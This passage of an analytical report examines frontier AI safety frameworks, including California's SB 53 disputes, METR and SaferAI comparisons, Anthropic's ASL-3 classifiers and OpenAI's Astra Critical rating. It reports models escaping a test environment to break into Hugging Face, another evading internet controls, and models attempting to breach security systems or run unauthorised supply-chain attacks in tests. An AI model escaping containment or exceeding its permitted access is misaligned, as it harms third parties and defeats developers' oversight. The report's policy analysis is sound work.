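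It is less clear whether the separation would hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the RSP fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself in its introduction as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", which is close to the statutory wording. The law also bans any misleading public statement by a developer about how it manages such risks, so Anthropic could still get into legal trouble by claiming to follow the RSP when it did not.

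OpenAI made the same separation in May 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost five months. Its Frontier Governance Framework is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the document it owes under the European Code. OpenAI notes that this framework partly overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation for its approach, including internal practices that OpenAI says go beyond what the law requires. By May 2026, OpenAI had already seen what could happen when people treated the Preparedness Framework as a legal text.

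### The first accusation under SB 53

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, and the first model of any kind to receive that rating. For such models, the framework called for safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had pressed xAI about its missed deadline, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. Doing so would have breached OpenAI's own framework, and so potentially SB 53.

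Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The company called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal advisory group had found no such autonomy in this model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures.

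The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI may have intended its framework to be read this way. But it published the clarification in the safety report for the model in question, so the public learned of the narrower rule only when OpenAI needed it. Ambiguity is also a limited defence under SB 53. The law excuses a misleading statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it contains no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. California's Attorney General would first have to bring a case, and a court would then have to decide what the framework meant. His office told Nolan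 that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The accusation shows one effect of making frameworks compulsory. A vague clause that once drew only criticism on internet forums can now be the subject of a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to write more precisely or promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company not break the plan or lie about it.

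### After the Hugging Face break-in

A much more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, and told it to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), referred to consumer protection and data privacy laws. California's Attorney General did not sign it, and CSIS's comparison of frontier AI bills included none from the fifteen states.

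SB 53 is poorly suited to an incident like this, because a developer might not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody. Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill was broader until a late amendment narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm.

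On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, who thought the cost of such rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

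OpenAI had by then tightened its own security, which it said had greatly hampered its research, so the new rules would have mainly affected companies that had not. Like Anthropic's endorsement the year before, OpenAI's request would have made rivals take on a burden the company already bore. Lehane has gone further and called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in pause mechanism, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No American law has yet contained such a mechanism, and it would restrict OpenAI as much as anyone. Backing a specific bill would be stronger evidence of conviction, because OpenAI risks little by calling for a pause mechanism while the federal government wants only light regulation.

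So far, the federal government has obtained only another voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the European Code. The external auditor is notable because California and New York had both dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their laws a year earlier. If one of the six companies copied that promise into its framework under SB 53, California could fine the company for breaking it.

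## How much of the original design is in the later frameworks?

Developers choose most of what their frameworks promise, so counting frameworks shows little about how far Anthropic's idea spread. One has to compare their contents, for either fidelity or adequacy. Fidelity is whether a later framework contains what the earlier one had. Adequacy is whether a company would keep its risks acceptably low if it did everything in its framework.

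A framework's resemblance to Anthropic's 2023 policy does not show how good it is, since an exact copy would repeat any misplaced threshold, and a company that discarded Anthropic's scheme could write something better. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that outsiders grade frameworks partly on "credibility", meaning how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company adheres to it. They treated whether the company will adhere as a separate matter. They also cautioned that matching the best current practice might not be enough, since the ideal framework might have a company train no frontier models until someone could formally verify that they were safe.

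### What twelve frameworks have in common

The best evidence of how closely later frameworks follow the original design is the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR searched the twelve published frameworks for nine elements and quoted the passages it found.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | None |
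| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Policy for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

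A company could write the elements found in all twelve frameworks without thinking about catastrophe. In its passage on accountability, for instance, Cohere says that its chief executive lets the chief scientist decide whether a product is ready for customers, and that it publishes documentation about its models. Most software companies could say something similar. The elements particular to a responsible scaling policy, such as thresholds and conditions for stopping, are missing from a quarter to a third of the frameworks.

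Full capability elicitation is the rarest element. It means testing a model in a way that brings out everything it can do, for example by removing its training to refuse requests and giving it tools. Anthropic's first policy included this by counting any ability that further work could bring out at low cost. If a company skips this step, a dangerous model may look harmless because it refuses requests during the test, and the promises attached to the threshold will not take effect.

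METR compiled its list of elements in August 2024 from the first three frameworks, so the list leaves out anything that only Anthropic had promised, such as budgeting for a pause. METR also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, instead of the 2023 original. Its table therefore shows how closely the later frameworks resemble the early group, and probably overstates how much of Anthropic's original policy they kept.

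METR's table doesn't rate the strength of the clauses, which varies a great deal. Microsoft promised that if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment until its methods could do so. G42 followed Anthropic's first policy in separating safeguards against misuse from those against theft. It must restrict deployment if it can't achieve the necessary protection against misuse, and pause development if it can't achieve the necessary security. NVIDIA gets the same credit for halting development because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though that phrase doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary.

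In the passage METR quotes, Google DeepMind does not directly promise to stop. The company described when it would consider a model acceptable for further development or deployment, but it introduced the conditions with "if, for example", so it could accept a model on other grounds. One of its examples is that the model's security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. In its entry on halting deployment, METR quotes two passages from OpenAI. In one, an internal advisory group can find the safeguards insufficient. In the other, the company's leaders make the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", so they can either stop a release or go ahead with it.

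### Nine companies on biological weapons

The differences are easier to see in a single clause, the threshold for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. By the end of 2025, seven developers had worded it as follows, according to the passages in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
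| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Not stated in the clause |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people at its high level, low-skilled people at its critical level | "Meaningful uplift"; "significantly lowers the barriers" | Not stated in the clause |
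| Meta | People with low or moderate skill | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | What is already possible |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift", enough to succeed reliably | Public research and existing tools |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | "Enabling" that person | Not stated in the clause |

All seven companies describe roughly the same danger, a model that supplies the expertise an attacker lacks. The later frameworks follow the original closely here, but they also share its weakness. Anthropic's 2023 threshold depended on the undefined word "substantially", and the later frameworks replaced it with "significantly", "meaningful" or "material" without saying how to measure them either.

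A model has to give more help to someone who has taken one biology course than to someone with a science degree, so models will reach a threshold later if it is based on a beginner. Microsoft's scale reflects this difference by rating help with a known weapon as a high risk if the user has a scientific education and as a critical risk if the user has little skill. If the thresholds are read literally, a model could cross Anthropic's and still fall short of G42's.

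The comparison in the last column is even more important. Suppose a company builds a model that gives a novice real help, and a rival's public model already gives about the same amount. In 2023 Anthropic measured danger against a world without other companies' language models, so the rival's model would not make the new one count as less dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept this protection in their thresholds by comparing a model with the tools of 2021 or with a world without generative AI. Amazon left this case unclear, since a rival's chatbot might count as an existing tool.

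Meta largely gave up the protection against a race to the bottom that Anthropic had wanted. A model that only matches a rival's does not "uniquely" enable anything, so it would not reach the critical level at which Meta promises to stop development. Meta also has a lower level, at which it will not release a model, and this requires only "significant uplift" towards an attack. But if another company releases a dangerous model, Meta's duty to stop developing its own version becomes weaker.

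Companies that agree on which ability is dangerous may still secure models that have it differently. Google DeepMind recommends the second of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, for a model that reaches its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That level should stop most professional but opportunistic thieves. RAND's third level should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and Microsoft promises roughly this for high-risk models. Anthropic's corresponding standard also covers organised crime, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees. A group that wanted to steal such a model would have good reason to try the company with the weakest security first. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues more generally that a company's safety measures are less effective if other companies lack comparable ones.

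Cohere and NVIDIA wrote frameworks that address a different question from the original policies. Cohere's is mainly about risks to its business customers, and biological weapons are not among the threats that METR lists for it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Cohere said it left out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because studies of how likely these dangers are were "limited in their methodological maturity". Although the research is young, Anthropic and METR had proposed these policies precisely because nobody could predict when dangerous abilities would appear, so a company that waits for mature evidence has abandoned one of the policies' main purposes.

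NVIDIA kept biological weapons on its list of possible risks, along with cyber attacks, persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination. It sorts models by their abilities, intended use and degree of autonomy, and defines risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and observability. METR found no capability threshold in either company's framework. The lack of thresholds is a clear loss of fidelity to the original design, though in principle a company that estimates likelihood and severity is closer to established risk management than Anthropic was in 2023. Whether NVIDIA's method would work in practice is a question of adequacy rather than fidelity.

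### Would the frameworks control the risk?

Siméon Campos's organisation, SaferAI, tried to measure how adequate the frameworks were in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each of the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, based on a risk-management scheme that Campos and colleagues had adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the people who make the decisions.

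A company got 0% if its framework did not mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than statements of what the company might do. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups and another did it for governance, then two more checked every score for consistency.

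The results are below, next to the number of METR's nine elements that each framework contains.

| Developer | METR's elements | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

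The median score is 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision on every criterion from any of the frameworks.

Frameworks with more of METR's elements tend to get higher scores from SaferAI, partly because both organisations give credit for some of the same things. But the six companies with all nine elements have scores ranging from 18% to 34%. A framework can include an element METR looks for and still score low on SaferAI's related criteria. METR found that nine frameworks address when to run tests, yet SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for timing because they did not commit to a regular schedule. METR found accountability measures in every framework, yet seven companies scored 0% on internal audit and eight scored 0% on having an executive responsible for risk.

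SaferAI did not score Anthropic's 2023 text in this study. Like METR, it used version 2.2, and it finished its assessment before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 2.2 scored only 34%, so a perfect copy of it would have scored the same, while the median framework scored 18%. The median framework falls 82 points short of full marks and Anthropic's falls 66 points short, which suggests that imperfect copying explains the smaller part of the median framework's shortfall. The comparison is crude because the frameworks do not always fail the same criteria.

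The largest gaps fit this reading, because Campos had already found the same faults in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, and none scored above 10% on searching for unknown kinds of risk. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is close to Anthropic's first definition of a catastrophe. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

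Measures against models that act outside their developers' control were also very weak, with a median score of 6%. This gap is easier to excuse, because researchers don't yet know how to make such measures reliable. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that a model was safe but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches.

Campos co-wrote the study, so it partly measures companies against his own earlier criticism. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Neither fact discredits the results, since anyone can check whether a framework states a probability, and the company Campos criticised most in 2023 came first. But G42's rank calls for a little caution, because its framework was likely to contain things SaferAI looks for.

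The scores also depend on judgement, as SaferAI acknowledges. On promises to halt development, it gave its highest mark, 50%, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and 25% or less to everyone else. xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. Microsoft and G42 plainly promised to pause but scored lower, and the reason is unclear. SaferAI also reported that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, although xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. SaferAI may have classed that rule under another heading.

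A more basic limit is that SaferAI checked whether a company had a process, not how good the process was. A company could score well for a clearly defined threshold that was set far too high to catch anything. It could also manage risk better or worse in private than its framework suggests. The scores show whether a framework has the parts that other dangerous industries consider necessary, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would prevent a catastrophe. Alaga and colleagues would require a convincing explanation of how each threshold and safeguard keeps the risk acceptable. SaferAI also looked for such an explanation, and no company justified its pairings of thresholds and safeguards well enough to score above 50%.

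Other ratings match SaferAI's on the leading companies and the generally low standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 (C) for OpenAI and 2.01 (C) for Google DeepMind. The grades only partly reflect frameworks, because the index also covers matters such as documented harms. The institute found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. It collected evidence until June 2026, later than SaferAI did, so the fuller frameworks had apparently not closed the main gaps.

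The ratings differ more for the companies below the top two. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI says such differences arise because it focuses narrowly on what companies commit to in their frameworks, while other raters also count safety research and published test results. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios in unusual detail, which helped its SaferAI rating. The one-point difference in SaferAI's ratings is not a reliable guide to which of the two companies is safer.

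### The case for vague wording

Words such as "may" and "as appropriate" account for much of the difference between a strong clause and a weak one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found such wording in most of the promises to pause and in many other places. Companies also tended to promise to develop a safeguard instead of naming one. Anthropic, for example, committed to developing plans to audit its security.

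There is a reasonable defence of qualitative thresholds. Microsoft said it used them because they offered "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks was still evolving. A company that commits to a precise number too early may later find that the number measures the wrong thing. Rigid promises can also distort a company's assessment of risk, presumably because staff who know that one answer will stop a project have an incentive to find the other. SaferAI accepted that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help a company learn. It is much less suitable for a framework that regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to, which is how California and the European Union now use these documents.

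The immaturity of AI testing excuses gaps in some parts of a framework better than in others. A company that adopted the best available provisions on analysing risk would still score only 39%, which suggests that good methods don't exist yet. A company that did the same for governance would score 75%, but the median company scores 20%. Companies don't need a mature science of evaluation to appoint an independent auditor or say who can block a release. Banks and nuclear operators have done such things for decades, so AI companies have a poor excuse for leaving them out.

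Even on thresholds, companies could often be more precise than they are. OpenAI wrote that its critical level for self-improving AI would include a model that produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a minimum rate of progress for automated AI research that would cover the three leading companies' existing wording. If their thresholds can be put on a common scale, outsiders can compare and audit them.

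A precise number can still be a poor threshold. Magic promised to halt development if its models scored above 50% on a public coding test before it had proper tests for dangerous abilities. The rule is clear, but a coding score is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and Magic reserved the right to raise the figure. xAI's limit of answering one in 20 restricted questions measures how often a model answers, not how much harm the answers could do. Both companies scored below the median overall.

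### What was copied and what was lost

The if-then structure spread most widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments a key part of these frameworks and describes a common sequence in which a company tests a model's abilities, adds safeguards, and then judges how much risk remains. The frameworks also share subjects, most commonly biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research.

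Some wording spread too. In 2024 Google DeepMind had a threshold for a model that could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft's framework, published the following year, uses almost the same wording, as the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show. Anthropic and Magic both worry about a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI systems scale. Magic published its policy in mid-2024, before the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, so either company may have taken the phrase from the other, or both may have taken it from a common source.

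Naver's framework, one of the lowest-scoring in SaferAI's study, contains a testing rule that two of the leading companies have since loosened. Naver plans to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, a schedule much like the one Google DeepMind published in May 2024. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework has no such schedule and instead calls for a new assessment when a model has meaningful new capabilities. Anthropic had already lengthened its interval from three months to six.

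Later companies also added material of their own. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. G42 promised a yearly external audit, NVIDIA planned safety drills for its staff, and Amazon described its security in more detail than any other company.

The parts that spread least well are mostly the ones that would burden a company, such as thorough elicitation, a fixed schedule of tests, and a promise to stop that doesn't depend on the company's discretion or on what its rivals have already released. This is roughly what one would expect from developers under reputational pressure, who would copy the visible structure and soften the demanding clauses. Developers who sincerely doubted the original clauses might have done the same, but they would have had reason to explain what they changed and why, as Cohere did when it rejected certain risks.

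G42 looks like an exception, since it kept both conditions for stopping and added an audit. But it had SaferAI's help, and its promises may be easy to keep. If a G42 model does worse on public tests than another company's model that evaluators have found safely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. A company that stays behind the leaders might therefore never trigger its strict clauses.

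## Did the frameworks change what developers did?

A company that follows its framework only when doing so requires no sacrifice has decoupled its policy from its practice, in Meyer and Rowan's sense. The useful cases are therefore those where a developer had to spend money, annoy its customers or hold something back. There are only a few, nearly all from Anthropic and OpenAI. The reason the company acted also matters. A developer that adds safeguards because a model reached a published threshold is following its framework, but one that stops work after an accident might have done so without any framework.

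### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. The relevant threshold concerned helping people with a basic scientific background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some test tasks related to such weapons, including some about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, another new model, improved less and did not come close to the threshold, so the tests did at least distinguish between the two new models.

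Anthropic's RSP required it to use ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, although the company called the decision a precaution. By 2025 the policy required these safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and Anthropic could not yet say that about Opus 4. It had not established that the model was over the threshold either, and said it might later go back to the weaker safeguards.

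The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of dangerous material, at first only material related to biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get round a model's defences, because biosecurity experts had advised that an attacker would mostly need help over a long period rather than a single fact from a textbook. To protect the weights from theft, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. It also began limiting how much data could leave the systems that held them, because the weights are so large that a thief would have to move a conspicuous amount of data.

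This was a lower standard than the one Amodei had described in 2023, when he told governments that a deployed ASL-3 model must never produce such information. Probably no developer could have met that earlier standard. Anthropic now expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to strengthen the classifiers against each one within days or weeks. Outside researchers, some working for rewards, had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them.

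Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, were among those who advised Anthropic on how an attack might unfold. Anthropic itself decided whether the model needed ASL-3 and whether the safeguards were good enough. The safeguards required staff time and extra computing, and they sometimes blocked legitimate requests. But they were ready when the model was, so the episode did not test the pause commitment.

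### What Karnofsky saw inside Anthropic

Karnofsky, whose main job at Anthropic was the RSP, wrote in February 2026 that the company would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. He said researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it, but he put more weight on how it helped coordinate other people's work. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and maintain them as it changed, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partner companies that offered Claude had to run the same classifiers. They all had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A publicly declared goal, with a senior officer following up on it, made it hard for any of them to neglect the work.

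Publishing a report on the safeguards had a similar effect. Karnofsky had seen staff point out, when considering a change, that they would have to explain it in the next update. This is close to the forcing function he had hoped for in 2023. He remained unsure whether such strong protection on a few topics had been worth the effort.

Karnofsky's account of security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, but he worried that concentrating on theft of the weights had taken attention away from the many small, dull improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably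 met even without its new limits on outgoing data. If people inside the company read the standard so differently, an outsider had little chance of telling whether the company had met it.

The next level caused worse problems. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it amounted to the same thing. The goal was so remote that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable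 call.

He wrote this while defending the removal of the pause commitment, so he had a reason to stress the harm the commitment did. But it is also an embarrassing admission about his own employer's risk assessments, and what he describes is what one would expect. Declaring a model dangerous in 2025 obliged Anthropic to run classifiers and tighten its security, whereas doing the same for the next model might have obliged it to stop. Anthropic's own employees had to make that judgement, and stopping would have hurt the company.

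### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same?

About two months after Anthropic, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The tests could understate or overstate the model's ability. OpenAI tested versions trained to help even with dangerous requests, but warned that better prompting or further training might bring out more ability than it had seen. A model that could look up answers online might also score well without being able to work them out.

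OpenAI activated its safeguards anyway. According to Fortune (2025), they included refusing suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review. Fortune quoted a member of OpenAI's staff saying that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. OpenAI also applied the same rating to the main reasoning model in GPT-5, according to that model's system card.

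SecureBio ran outside tests of ChatGPT agent's biological abilities and tried to get past its safeguards, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Outsiders could see much less of OpenAI's security. In the forum post *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls that a High rating called for, and that outsiders could not have disproved a claim that it did. The critic also found it unclear which abilities would trigger OpenAI's safeguards against a misbehaving model. This ambiguity was central to the accusation under SB 53 seven months later.

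Google DeepMind also strengthened its safeguards in 2025. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all applied stronger protections to new models in the preceding months. In each case, the company's own tests could not rule out that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. The protections included tighter security, limits on how people could use the models, and real-time monitoring.

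Three rivals took similar precautions within about half a year. Anthropic probably made this easier for the others, since it had published its methods partly to help other developers, and a rival that released a comparable model without such safeguards would have looked careless. But OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching its own biology threshold, and it would have needed time to build the safeguards. The simplest explanation is that all three companies' models became good at biology at around the same time, and all three had already written down what they would do about it. In that case the frameworks influenced what the companies did, whether or not anyone copied Anthropic's classifiers.

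It is harder to say how much this improved safety. Bengio and colleagues also cited developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Given ten attempts, attackers succeeded about half the time. The biology classifiers guard a much narrower area and may do better, but the figure is a reason not to assume that adding a safeguard prevents misuse.

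In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and the company again went ahead with the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company has since strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch by combining trained refusals, classifiers and later checks for misuse.

### The first Critical rating

The Preparedness Framework has always had a level above High, and in August 2026 OpenAI thought for the first time that a model might have reached it. The model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI held back several things that summer and autumn, for different reasons:

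| 2026 | What prompted the decision | What OpenAI held back |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | A security incident | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
| 7 August | A framework threshold that Astra might have reached | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 1 September | The same threshold, which OpenAI now believed Astra had reached | General access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities |
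| September | Another security incident | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | Poor results on tests of honesty and staying within instructions | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |

A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule this out, and published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was still preliminary.

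The evidence became stronger over the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

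OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra is the clearest case so far of a framework threshold slowing a developer down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls and moved safety research to the more secure systems first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of the paused workloads were still on hold.

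The framework's effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI was already tightening its security after the July incident. But OpenAI linked some measures specifically to Astra's possible Critical rating. After the incident, it had required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, trained or was tested with tools. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest level of security. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

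OpenAI also restricted the release. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities at first, with wider access for defenders later. The safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. For customers who use the model through OpenAI's API, a flagged task would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to accept these limits and interruptions, although a Critical rating is also good publicity for a model's abilities.

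Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or significantly slow development on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's delay lasted weeks and affected only part of its work, so it doesn't refute him. But it went further than the precautions of 2025, when companies added safeguards and went ahead with their releases.

OpenAI made the rating itself and also judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to jailbreak it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, where the models were supposed to solve a difficult task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended.

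Britain's AI Security Institute, an outside body, got a less reassuring result. It found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. (Such attacks tamper with software that others rely on.) The institute stressed that no real systems were involved. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both results may be correct, but anyone who read only OpenAI's account would have got too favourable a picture.

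### Pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI's longest interruptions followed security incidents. After its models broke out of a test environment in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

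The July incident exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards then used for its public products would have prevented the break-in. It had not applied the same protection to all its internal training and testing, which left other companies less protected from its experiments. The framework required safeguards against severe harm during development only for models rated Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, and it was not involved in the incident. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

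In September another internal model got around the controls that were supposed to keep it off the internet during training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, testing them and using them with tools until it had added more precautions. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

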